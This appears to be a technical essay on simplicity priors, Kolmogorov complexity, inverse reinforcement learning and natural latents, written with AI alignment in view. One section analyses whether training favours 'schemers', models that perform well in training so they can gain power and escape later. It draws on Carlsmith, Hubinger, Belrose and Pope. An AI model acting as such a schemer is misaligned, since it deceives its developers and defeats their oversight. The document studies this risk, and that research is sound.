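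A good fit would not reveal such an error. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the most common model can fit any policy that gives every action some probability, because there is always a reward for which the model predicts exactly that policy. Such a reward exists even if the model of behavior is wrong, but it need not be the agent's own. It is closely related to R_π, which rewards the agent for doing whatever it already does.

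With fewer possible rewards, it can at least become possible to detect a wrong planner. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention. The researchers tried to explain its driving with an additional reward, random errors and a different discount rate, and found a simple scenario in which no combination of these worked. They model the driver's attention explicitly instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends a more general assumption called resource rationality, which treats biases as sensible ways of saving mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier doubted this idea because it seemed extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

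People may also still be learning how to pursue their goals while they are being observed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero, it can identify the best action by copying the person's latest choice, but no method can guarantee good estimates of how much better that action is than the others. If the observer instead assumes that the person settles into a known pattern of noisy choice, in which better actions are more frequent by a fixed formula, it can recover the sizes of the rewards by counting actions, up to a constant that it has to fix in advance. How often the person picks a worse action then shows how much worse it is, but only because the observer has assumed how mistakes depend on rewards.

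## The argument that training favours schemers because they are simple

Developers who want to know an AI system's goals have to infer them from its behavior, but the system may have a reason to mislead them. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it understands how its developers are training it and performs well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He estimates a probability of about 25% that a model is a schemer if it is goal-directed, aware of its own situation, somewhat better than human level, and trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

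Carlsmith's main reason is that a very wide variety of goals would give a model a motive to scheme, while only a few specific goals would make it perform well without scheming. A related argument holds that training prefers simple models and that schemers can have simpler goals. Carlsmith gives this argument little independent weight, but it has been influential, it borrows from Kolmogorov complexity, and one can estimate in bits how much simpler a schemer's goals could be.

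### What a schemer would save

Carlsmith takes the argument from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compares three kinds of model that all perform perfectly in training. He uses an analogy by Buck Shlegeris in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has God's own values, Martin Luther because he wants to obey whatever is written in it, and Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemer, because he wants to stay out of hell.

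Hubinger's analysis of simplicity assumes that all the models have the same knowledge of the world and the same procedure for finding good actions. The complexity of a model is then roughly

complexity of the world model + complexity of the search procedure + complexity of the goal,

and only the last term varies. A model that behaves well without scheming needs the goal its developers specified, or one that happens to agree with it throughout training, or a desire for reward itself. A schemer can have any long-term goal that is easier to achieve with more power, so training can pick the simplest of these.

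Carlsmith distinguishes several senses of "simple". Re-writing simplicity is the length of the network's algorithm when it is rewritten as a program in a language such as Python. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity and depends on the language. Carlsmith says he does not know when the additive constant from the choice of language matters to an analysis like this one. He prefers parameter simplicity, the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm, because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. A goal that uses fewer parameters leaves more for work that earns reward.

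"Simple" can also just mean "probable", a sense called trivial simplicity. If any of a thousand townspeople could be the murderer, "a man did it" is simpler in this sense than "a man with brown hair and a dog did it". If "simple" has this meaning, it is circular to argue that schemers are probable because they are simple.

### How much fifty bits are worth

Carlsmith first uses the size of a concept to estimate an upper limit on the saving. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would then save at most about a millionth of the network's parameters.

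A schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to know what its developers reward. Both it and an honest model already have the concept in their world models, so the honest model's goal only has to point to it. A model with 2^50 concepts could give each one a 50-bit label, so an efficient labeling needs at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest non-scheming goal has a label of about average length and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

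The argument assumes that some concepts are easier to point to than others. Carlsmith imagines a numbered database, with the specified goal at location 12,634 and some goal that motivates scheming among the first hundred. The shorter address would save about seven bits. But he sees no clear reason why a model that already has both concepts should need fewer extra parameters to pursue "pleasure" than to pursue "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect beauty.

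Carlsmith concludes that schemers' advantage in simplicity is probably very small. This is right if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses, since fifty parameters out of a trillion can hardly affect a model's reward. But under a simplicity prior, a model that is seven bits simpler is favoured by about 130 to 1, and one that is fifty bits simpler by about 10^15 to 1. Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that training selects models in this way.

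Anyone who does assume it still has to choose a language. A fifty-bit saving would be decisive under a prior based on program length, but it is far below the 747 bits needed to guarantee that a ranking stays the same in both of Tromp's languages. The random weights with which a network starts training could also penalize every additional parameter, and that penalty would not depend on a programming language. But it would be a fact about a particular network, and somebody would have to establish it.

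Carlsmith also objects that if training selected very strongly for simple goals, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that happened to be "maximize hydrogen", a model trained only to collect gold coins would come to care about hydrogen, which he finds hard to believe. One could reply that goals become simpler when they are prominent in training, but this would also make the specified goal and the desire for reward simpler. He adds that a model that expected training to keep simplifying its goal would have less reason to scheme, because its current goal would not survive anyway.

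Scheming also requires extra reasoning, such as working out why reward is useful and watching for a chance to escape. This reasoning takes time and perhaps additional parameters. Carlsmith guesses that these disadvantages substantially outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal. He concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things equal, but that the difference may be quite small.

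### A parody and some newer versions

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the argument altogether. They say that if "simple" means having a short description in an efficient language, it is only another word for "likely". Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. They also parody the argument by noting that a network that overfits (fits its training examples but fails on new ones) could compute something as simple as a constant on all other inputs. Simplicity should therefore favour overfitting, yet networks generalize well.

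Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different function does not seem simple. A rough count of bits supports him. One of Belrose and Pope's examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. A program that stores the answers needs about 14 bits for each, or nearly 14,000 bits in total, whereas an addition routine is far shorter in any ordinary language. The difference is larger than every constant Tromp lists, so the case for addition over memorization, unlike the schemer's fifty bits, does not depend on which ordinary language is chosen.

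Belrose and Pope's more promising point is that known tendencies of neural networks may be evidence against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, but a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle cue that it could escape. They put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith answered that this kind of evidence, if it holds up, could quickly outweigh any argument based on counting goals.

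Newer versions of the argument compare schemers with another kind of misaligned model, the fitness-seeker, which wants reward, or influence over the deployed system, for its own sake. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025), which uses this term, suggests that simplicity may favour both kinds over models with many separate motives, because one general goal covers every situation with fewer parameters. More possible goals lead to scheming, which favours schemers, but fitness-seekers are faster because they don't have to work out why reward is useful.

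Simplicity might even count against schemers. Mallen and Shlegeris note that if a schemer only ever pursues reward in training, it would be simpler to drop the circuitry for doing anything else. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, likewise describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that avoids unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. According to the group's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the misalignment of current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Simplicity can support either side, depending on whether one counts the bits in the goal or the bits in everything the model needs to pursue it.

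### A machine for any conclusion

One might hope to avoid these details by assuming only that training follows some simplicity prior, and then deriving a limit on the probability of a bad outcome. This is impossible. Let A be the set of value functions (rules for scoring outcomes) that are compatible with good performance in training, and let C be the catastrophic ones among them. If m(S) is the probability that a random program produces a function in S, then

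P(catastrophe) = m(C) / m(A).

Given an ordinary universal machine U and one catastrophic value function c in C, we can build a machine U_n that starts by reading n bits. If they are all 0, it runs the rest of its input on U. Otherwise, it outputs c and stops. U_n is universal because every program for U works on it with n zeros in front.

A random program on U_n produces the catastrophic function c with probability at least 1 − 2^-n, so the probability of catastrophe is at least that high. If the reserved blocks produce a harmless function from A instead, the probability of catastrophe is at most 2^-n. The table assumes that every random program on U produces a function in A and that 1% of these programs produce a catastrophic one.

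| Bits in the reserved block | P(catastrophe), block reserved for c | P(catastrophe), block reserved for a harmless function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary machine) | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 99.9999% | about 1 in 100 million |

Training normally rules out most functions, which makes the effect stronger. If only one random program in a thousand produces a function in A, a single reserved bit raises the probability of catastrophe to 99.9%, because c has very few alternatives.

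Changing from U to U_n lengthens other programs by only n bits. In the other direction, an interpreter that runs U_n on U must contain a description of c, so it is short if c is simple. The goals that a simplicity argument attributes to schemers are therefore the easiest to favour with a machine that looks innocent. The dogmatic priors that keep AIXI idle depend on the same freedom to choose the machine.

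It is well established that simplicity depends on the choice of machine or code. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that the probabilities two universal machines assign to a given sequence can differ by any ratio. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, observe that every probability distribution is a simplicity bias under some code. Such a code gives each outcome x a codeword of about log(1/P(x)) bits.

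This refutes any claim that a catastrophe, or a schemer, has at least or at most a certain probability under every simplicity prior. It does not refute claims about a specified training process. If a particular architecture, training method and dataset are shown to make c unlikely, U_n is not a counterexample, because nobody trains models on U_n. U_n also leaves the ranking of all functions other than c unchanged, because it adds the same n bits to each of their programs through U.

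### Counting every program

Even with the machine fixed, there is more than one way to measure simplicity. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* that one should count all the programs for a function f instead of only the shortest. His "alt-complexity" is

alt(f) = −log Σ 2^-l(p), where the sum covers every program p for f, and l(p) is its length.

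A function with two 17-bit programs has an alt-complexity of 16 bits. Alt-complexity can also reverse a ranking based on the shortest program. Suppose that, of the programs still compatible with the data, one 4-bit program predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs predict a 1. The shortest program predicts 0, but Solomonoff's prior favors 1 by three to two, because the total weights are 1/16 for 0 and 3/32 for 1.

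Soares thinks that the laws of physics support his measure. A program that simulates a universe has to specify an origin, the directions of the axes and many other conventions, although the physics is the same under any of them. Specifying each convention lengthens the program, but there are correspondingly more programs that simulate the same physics, so the conventions add nothing to alt-complexity.

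The coding theorem implies that the two measures differ by at most a constant for finite strings, as commenters pointed out. Soares accepted this and withdrew much of his claim that Kolmogorov complexity makes theorems needlessly awkward. But he replied that even a 10-bit constant would let a cluster of long programs have about a thousand times the weight of the shortest one, and that our universe might be such a case.

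The commenters are right that the choice of measure does not affect a result with O(1) slack, at least for finite strings. But the standard proof does not carry over directly to functions such as list sorting, because no general procedure can tell whether two programs compute the same function. Soares is also right that a bounded difference can still reverse the ranking of two hypotheses.

He has not shown that physics is an example. Showing this would require counting programs in a specified language, and his suggested factor of 512 is only an illustration. A program can also avoid most of the extra length needed to specify arbitrary conventions by using very simple ones, such as setting every free value to zero.

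The machine U_n shows how large the constant can be. With n = 20, the shortest programs for c are 20 bits long, but there are more than a million of them, so the alt-complexity of c is only about a millionth of a bit. A prior based on shortest programs alone gives c a probability of at least one half, while a prior that counts every program gives it more than 99.9999%. The coding theorem holds on this machine, but with a constant of about 20 bits.

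The same choice affects the argument about schemers. Hubinger compares the simplest model of each kind, but a thousand equally simple scheming goals would together have about ten bits more weight than one of them, which is more than the seven bits the schemer saved in Carlsmith's database.

### Looking for a natural machine

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's view that complexity estimates from reasonable machines should differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would practically settle the complexity of *War and Peace*. That is reasonable for a novel whose compressed text runs to millions of bits, but a difference of a few hundred bits is much too large for comparing two goals.

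*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* mentions a version of the short-interpreter rule that limits the size of the Turing machines' instruction tables, which also limits all the constants. But this rule would probably admit some dogmatic priors and some versions of U_n, since U_n adds only a small routine and a description of c to an ordinary machine.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) points out that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a way of encoding all the other machines, and that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. It still counts the choice among the field's outstanding problems. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) takes an experimental approach. It reports that several simple models of computation produced short strings with roughly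 similar frequencies, especially the most common ones, and it proposes treating this shared ranking as the natural one. However, the agreement was only partial, and the experiment required first deciding which models were natural enough to include.

Ebtekar and colleagues give the machine access to all the information its user already has, such as a snapshot of the internet, and no longer look for a neutral machine. They then measure how long a program has to be when it can use this information. A short command to download *Hamlet* is enough to produce its complete text. Carlsmith's move from representing a concept to pointing at one is similar, since the world model already contains the part that would need a long description.

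They prove that a Solomonoff predictor with this access has a total log loss at most slightly higher than that of any rival, unless the rival's code contains additional information about the data. This strong guarantee for prediction does not determine the probability of scheming. Reserving a 10-bit block for c raises the predictor's loss by at most 10 bits, yet it can raise the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 99.9%. Training data would not correct this prior, because a schemer and an honest model behave alike in training.

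The most direct remedy is to derive the prior from the network. One repeatedly draws the network's parameters at random, records which function it computes, and uses each function's frequency as its prior probability. Many parameter settings give the same function, and the probabilities of different functions vary by orders of magnitude, with simpler functions generally more probable. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes this simplicity bias as a well-defined property of the learning setup. The prior is defined without a universal machine, so a fixed event has a definite probability.

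Sterkenburg warns against treating such a prior as an approximation to Solomonoff's. For any computable learning method, one can choose a universal machine and limits on computation under which the method counts as an approximation, so calling it one explains nothing. He would rather ask which kinds of data the network's particular bias suits. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about the Levin bound, which implies that complex functions have low prior probability. As he understands it, the theorem applies to any distribution over parameters, because knowing the distribution makes its likely functions easy to encode. He finds experiments that use a practical measure of complexity more informative.

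A commenter on the behavioral selection model says that arguments about schemers, too, have to start from the prior of actual neural networks when they count possible goals. This would be difficult. Random parameters describe a network before training, and Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question what the bias of random parameters implies for practical training methods. An advanced model's goals would form after it had learned a great deal about the world, when its prior would be quite different from that of a random network. Researchers would also need to recognize schemers among the networks they sampled, and good performance in training would not distinguish them.

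## When two minds find the same concepts: natural latents

A network's goals would be much easier to work out if its concepts matched human ones. Developers could look for the network's concept of harm, compare it with their own, and train the network to avoid whatever that concept covers. If the network's concepts were very different from human ones, it might not have a concept of harm at all.

There is some evidence that different minds form the same concepts. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell point out in *Natural Latents* (2025) that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the concept before they hear the word. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people can interpret. But this doesn't guarantee a match, because two theories can make the same predictions with quite different internal parts, as the philosopher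 W. V. O. Quine stressed. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which some of the parts have to agree. They have proved one theorem about individual strings, which relies on the chain rule and has a logarithmic error term, and another about probabilities, which has no such term.

### A drink with no name

The string theorem comes from the post *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024). The post describes a customer and a bartender who are both ideal reasoners using Solomonoff's prior. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those, and the bartender serves a drink that matches what the customer expected. Pointing at one glass conveys very little information, so if the customer classified drinks by color and the bartender by alcohol content, a customer who wanted a blue drink could get a pink one.

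Suppose both have seen the same drinks, recorded as strings x1 to xn. Each looks for a summary Λ of what the drinks have in common, and leaves the details of each drink to a separate string φi. A fixed machine must be able to print xi from Λ and φi. The theorem uses two conditions:

- Mediation: Λ and all the φi together are within ε bits of the shortest such description of the whole collection.
- Redundancy: for every single drink i, Λ and φi are within ε' bits of the shortest such description of xi.

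Under mediation, Λ has to contain anything that two drinks share, since the description would otherwise repeat it. Under redundancy, Λ can't contain anything that one of the drinks lacks, since that would be surplus in the description of that drink. A summary that meets both conditions is a natural latent. ("Latent" is the statistical term for a variable that nobody observes directly.)

For example, suppose two records each contain the same random 100,000-bit recipe, followed by half a billion bits of unrelated noise. The recipe meets both conditions, mediation and redundancy. A summary made up of both complete records meets only mediation, and an empty summary meets only redundancy.

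The theorem states that if Λ satisfies mediation and Λ' satisfies redundancy, then

K(Λ'|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε' + log K(x)),

where x is the whole collection. If the customer's and the bartender's summaries each satisfy both conditions, a short program can therefore compute either one from the other.

### Nine uses of the chain rule

The proof needs only two records, x1 and x2. It works because Λ contains everything they share and Λ' contains only what they share. Wentworth and Lorell present it with diagrams in which arrows connect strings, but ordinary algebra makes the errors easier to count.

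Mediation comes first. The machine could use a shortest program for both records as Λ, and the numbers 1 and 2 as φ1 and φ2. A nearly shortest description therefore can't be much longer than K(x1,x2). Since φ1 is enough to get x1 from Λ, K(x1|Λ) is at most the length of φ1 plus the cost of writing down that length, and the same goes for φ2 and for Λ itself. It follows that

K(Λ) + K(x1|Λ) + K(x2|Λ) − K(Λ,x1,x2) ≤ ε + slack.

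This step doesn't need the chain rule. The left-hand side measures how much x1 and x2 still share once Λ is known.

By redundancy, Λ' and φ'1 form a program for x1 that is within ε' bits of the shortest. The chain rule in one order shows that the pair of this program and its output x1 is no more complex than the program alone. In the other order, it shows that the pair's complexity is K(x1) plus the complexity of the program given x1. Subtracting K(x1) gives K(Λ'|x1) ≤ ε' + slack. The same argument holds for x2, so the proof has used the chain rule four times so far.

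The last part combines these results in four steps, each up to slack:

1. K(Λ'|Λ) = K(x1|Λ) + K(Λ'|x1,Λ) − K(x1|Λ',Λ), from splitting the pair (x1,Λ') in both orders, which takes two uses.
2. K(x1|Λ',Λ) ≥ K(x1|x2,Λ) − K(Λ'|x2,Λ), because also knowing x2 can't make x1 harder to describe. This takes one use.
3. K(x1|x2,Λ) ≥ K(x1,x2|Λ) − K(x2|Λ), with one use.
4. K(x1,x2|Λ) ≥ K(Λ,x1,x2) − K(Λ), with one use.

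Substituting each line into the one before gives

K(Λ'|Λ) ≤ K(Λ'|x1) + K(Λ'|x2) + [K(Λ) + K(x1|Λ) + K(x2|Λ) − K(Λ,x1,x2)] + slack,

and the earlier steps limit every term on the right. So K(Λ'|Λ) is at most ε + 2ε' plus slack.

Only three of the nine uses of the chain rule need its hard half, which adds a logarithmic error term. Two are in the redundancy step, one for each record, and the third is in the first line of the list. For 10^9 bits of data the logarithm is about 30, so these three uses contribute up to 90 bits. The proof also includes the lengths of five strings or pairs of strings, which take about 40 bits each in self-delimiting form. The total is 290 bits, or roughly ten logarithms.

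The remaining constants may well be larger than this. The other six uses need the easy half of the chain rule, and Tromp's program for that half is 657 bits long. Six copies would take about 3,900 bits, although a careful programmer would share code between the steps.

### What fits into 300 bits

A 300-bit translating program is tiny compared with a 100,000-bit summary. Even if the constants bring the total to 4,000 bits, the two summaries share at least 96% of their information. An error of that size is far too small to undermine the claim that two ideal reasoners would find largely the same summary.

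The claim that both mean the same thing by "harm" is much less secure. Specifying a position in a 100,000-bit summary takes about 17 bits, so a program that reverses the clause there needs those 17 bits plus a fixed set of instructions. With 300 bits, there is room for about 17 such reversals. If the human concept includes a clause that an injury counts as harm even when the victim never notices it, the theorem doesn't prevent the other summary from containing the opposite clause.

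The two conditions provide some protection. If the clause affects thousands of the records, a summary with the clause reversed needs corrections in the φ strings, and these corrections count toward the errors. But if it affects only one or two records, reversing it may add only a few bits to the errors. The guarantee is therefore weakest for unusual cases, where people would most like to rely on a machine's concepts.

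The same slack applies to the drink. The bartender makes a new drink by feeding fresh noise into Λ', and the customer can describe the result using Λ, the translating program and that noise. The description may be 300 bits longer than the customer expected, which is enough to name an extra ingredient. Under the customer's model, a surprise of 300 bits means odds of about 10^90 to 1 against.

If the concept has fewer than 300 bits, the theorem is trivially true, because a program of that size could print the concept. Even for a long concept, the short translating program may have to search through so many other programs that nobody could run it.

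### One machine and one stock of knowledge

The theorem assumes that both reasoners use the same universal machine. Wentworth and Lorell note that one can allow for different machines by adding the length of a program that simulates one on the other to ε and ε'. For Tromp's two languages, this would add at most 747 bits to ε'. Since ε' counts twice, the bound would rise by at most about 1,500 bits, which is small compared with 100,000.

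Background knowledge is a bigger problem. Real drinks have many things in common, such as glasses and liquids, and rarely fall into independent groups. Wentworth and Lorell therefore give the machine a database of everything else the reasoners know, and this is their main reason for expecting simple structure in a complicated world. But each reasoner should use only knowledge that the other also has. If an AI system's database contains 100,000 bits (about 12 kilobytes) of relevant knowledge that a person lacks, simulating its machine can take as many bits as the whole summary. A person and a model trained on much of the internet differ in knowledge by far more than that, but only knowledge that helps compress these records matters.

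One reader asked whether the factors hidden by the theorem's O-notation depend only on the machine or also on the number of records. The number matters because giving each of n records an index takes about n log n bits, or 10,000 bits for a thousand records. Wentworth and Lorell accept these extra bits because their number doesn't grow with the amount of detail in each record. They also note that two reasoners can compare their summaries using any two records and ignore the rest.

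With several kinds of drink, the reasoners also have to sort them the same way. Suppose drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 share one latent, drinks 3 and 4 another, and drinks 6 and 8 a third, with no information shared between the groups. Both reasoners will then find the same groups if they group any two drinks that share information. But two strings are only independent up to some threshold. If the threshold is 300 bits and a single beer shares 310 bits with a single cocktail, this rule merges all the beers with all the cocktails. Wentworth and Lorell leave open how the grouping behaves when independence is only approximate.

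### Whether such summaries exist

The theorem applies only to collections of strings that have a natural latent, and most have none. In a review of *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, Vanessa Kosoy welcomed the result as evidence that natural latents are more than a by-product of working with probabilistic diagrams, but noted that the post doesn't prove that any exist. She suggested constructing an example by choosing a complex program Λ that halts on every input, feeding it long random strings φi, and recording the outputs xi. She thought Λ would then probably be a natural latent of the outputs.

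This construction needs a further condition. Suppose Λ is a random string and the program flips the bits of φi wherever Λ has a one. Each output is as random as φi and contains no information about Λ, so describing it through Λ takes K(Λ) extra bits, and redundancy fails. The construction works if Λ can be recovered from each output alone, as in the example of the recipe followed by noise. It is therefore easy to build collections that have a natural latent. The theorem doesn't show whether photographs of drinks, or descriptions of harmful acts, form such a collection, which is an empirical question.

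Kosoy also pointed out the resemblance to sophistication, which also separates structure from noise, and she doubted that compression alone explains how people form categories. What people care about also influences which distinctions they draw. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one may differ by a few bits in a photograph, but everyone who eats mushrooms benefits from having a separate concept for each. Under the two conditions, a feature's weight depends on the number of bits it saves, not on its importance. Kosoy suggested that rate-distortion theory, the study of how much detail one can discard when some errors matter more than others, might partly correct this.

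### Conditions that almost hold

The theorem says that if two conditions nearly hold, then the conclusion nearly holds. For many facts about information this kind of step is invalid. Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*, study several, including one that Zhang and Yeung proved in 1997. Write I(A:B) for the information that A and B share, and I(A:B|C) for what they share once C is known. Then:

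If I(A:B) = 0 and I(A:B|C) = 0, then I(C:D) ≤ I(C:D|A) + I(C:D|B).

This holds for all random variables that satisfy the two conditions exactly. To show how badly it fails when they don't hold exactly, Kaced and Romashchenko use a finite plane whose coordinates are integers modulo a prime q. They choose a random non-vertical line C, choose two points A and B on it independently, and then choose a random parabola D that meets the line at exactly those points.

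The two points share no information given the line, and the line and the parabola share none given either point, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero. But the left-hand side is almost one bit, because a random line and a random parabola meet only about half the time, and these two are known to meet. The only condition that fails is I(A:B) = 0, and it fails by (log q)/q bits because the two points occasionally coincide. That is 0.01 bits for q = 1,009 and 0.00002 bits for a prime near a million, but the conclusion is off by about one bit in both cases.

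The corresponding statement for strings is also false. Some strings with lengths proportional to n satisfy both conditions up to O(log n) but violate the conclusion by an amount proportional to n. Kaced and Romashchenko had already announced this failure in a shorter paper, *On the Non-robustness of Essentially Conditional Information Inequalities* (2012). Three other inequalities of this kind do hold for strings, but with a much larger error. If their conditions hold up to log n, the conclusion holds only up to a multiple of √(n log n), and for at least one of them no better bound is possible. For 10^9 bits, √(n log n) is about 173,000, more than the whole 100,000-bit summary.

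The natural latents theorem avoids this problem. The inequality that combines its parts has no side conditions, since it holds for any Λ, Λ', x1 and x2. Kaced and Romashchenko use its entropy version without Λ in one of their own proofs:

H(W) ≤ H(W|V) + H(W|Z) + I(Z:V).

Inequalities without side conditions carry over from entropy to the Kolmogorov complexity of strings, up to a logarithmic term, and errors in mediation and redundancy add up. If the redundancy error grows by ten bits, the bound on the translating program's length grows by twenty. Claims that a natural latent exists don't follow from such an inequality, and small errors have caused much more trouble for those claims.

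### The same theorem with probabilities

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell replace the strings with random variables. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observations, X1 and X2, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent mediates if X1 and X2 are independent once its value is known. It is redundant if either observation alone determines it. The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions for two distant regions of the gas. Measuring either region reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of the two regions are otherwise unrelated.

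If Λ mediates with an error of ε_med and Λ' is redundant with an error of ε_red, both in bits, then

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

This is the bound from the string theorem without the logarithms, the constants or the universal machine, so we can calculate it for an actual case. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. Let Λ be the bias and Λ' the majority result of the first batch. The second batch reveals Λ' almost perfectly, except when the bias is close to one half, and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. Because the two batches are exactly independent given the bias, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

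Natural latents are provably the only latents with this guarantee. Bob may use X1 as his latent, because X1 and X2 are trivially independent given X1, and he may use X2 for the same reason. If Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's whatever he chooses, it has to be a function of X1 alone and also a function of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but only about the two observations. A system that predicts better than people do will often violate this requirement. The guarantee also holds only on average. An earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, warns that low entropy may not imply other senses of "approximately determined". An entropy of 0.12 bits implies that the best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time, but it also allows Alice's latent to be certain in 999 situations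 out of 1,000 and uncertain by 100 bits in the last one. As in the string version, two concepts could match almost everywhere and differ completely in rare situations.

### A factor of 1,771

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a looser definition of redundancy, which required only that once either observation is known, the other adds no information about the latent. Such a "stochastic" latent can contain random noise of its own, which makes it less useful as a shared concept. If all the conditions hold exactly, the noise is easy to remove. The possible pairs of observations then fall into separate blocks, the two observations are independent within each block, and the block's label is a natural latent that either observation determines.

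It was much harder to show that this still works when the conditions hold only approximately. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell posted a proof that the error grows by a factor of about nine, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it. A year later Lorell used language models to produce a new proof, in the computer-checked proof language Lean, that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. Others soon reduced this to 698 and then to 96. There is also a proof that the factor can't be below 1.948.

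The size of this factor determines whether the theorem is useful. Suppose a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits. The first version of the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 17.7 bits, and the improved version lowers this to 0.96 bits. If the two observations are answers to yes-or-no questions, a constant latent already has an error of at most one bit, so the first guarantee adds nothing and the second adds almost nothing.

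The claim becomes false if we make it slightly stricter by requiring the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, so that only the redundancy error can grow. Take two fair coins that usually show the same side, and a stochastic latent that reveals the first coin once in a thousand times and otherwise stays blank. This latent explains a thousandth of the information the coins share. A deterministic latent can't explain so small a fraction. Among the deterministic latents that explain any of the shared information, the one with the smallest redundancy error reveals a whole coin, and its error is a thousand times that of the stochastic latent. This factor grows without limit as the reveal becomes rarer.

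The mediation condition is also essential. When the looser redundancy condition holds exactly, a textbook result called the double Markov property provides a variable that each observation determines on its own and that contains everything the two observations reveal about the latent. Kaced and Romashchenko use this result to prove one of their inequalities, which they also prove is fragile. The result therefore can't extend to small errors with the new error at most a fixed multiple of the old one, because the inequality would then not be fragile.

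All of this concerns random variables. The correspondence between entropy and complexity covers inequalities among given strings, but not claims that another string exists, so the Lean proof does not by itself show that strings have natural latents.

### Concepts defined by recovery

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) includes the logarithmic slack in its definition of a concept. Hu wants to explain how concepts can change their boundaries, as when astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet, and still be easy to communicate. A set of strings forms a "determination", and each string in it is a concept, if each can be recovered from the others, so that K(xi | the others) is zero up to a logarithmic term. For example, if a record of experience is split into two parts, the record and its parts form a determination when any two of the three are enough to reconstruct the third.

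Hu regards this as a checkable condition, but the slack makes it hard to check for any particular mind. The logarithmic term has unspecified constants, and Hu explains that such statements implicitly refer to a family of growing strings. For a single finite record, some choice of constants makes every set of strings a determination. If we fix the slack at 300 bits, any string of complexity below 300 bits counts as recoverable from anything, so the definition can't distinguish a short concept from no concept.

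To find good ways of splitting experience A into parts B and C, Hu minimizes the excess information K(B) + K(C) − K(A). This penalizes parts that repeat each other or add something that was not in A. But leaving A whole, with an empty second part, already gives an excess of zero. Cutting an incompressible billion-bit record in two at any of about a billion places also gives an excess no larger than the slack. Hu proves that at most 2^(L + O(log K(A))) splits have an excess of L bits or less. If the coefficient on the logarithm is ten, this bound allows about 10^90 splits of the billion-bit record even when L is zero. Most of the selection must therefore come from something else, which in Hu's account is a "seed", such as a few examples of an avocado, from which another mind grows the same concept by a shared procedure.

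During this growth, each new piece of information goes to whichever existing concept gives the shortest total description. The comparison is again valid only up to logarithmic slack. Moving Pluto from the planets to the dwarf planets barely changes the length of a complete description of astronomy, so the difference may well be smaller than the slack. In practice, Hu would compare the output lengths of real compressors. This gives a definite answer, but a different compressor might give a different one.

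Hu also proves that two sources can share a lot of information that no concept of the required kind captures. Let A, C and Z be random n-bit numbers, and let B = Z × A and D = Z + C, with arithmetic modulo a prime. The pair (A,C) shares about n bits with the pair (B,D), but no string X makes both (A,C,X) and (B,D,X) determinations. With n = 1,000, someone who knew A and C would have about 1,000 bits in common with someone who knew B and D, but they could not turn those bits into a concept that links A to C for one of them and B to D for the other.

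## Whether a good regulator must contain a model of its world

Before comparing a machine's concepts with human ones, one might ask whether a system needs a model of its surroundings to act successfully. The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) gave a famous answer in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, where they claimed to prove that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, such as a thermostat or an airport's control tower.

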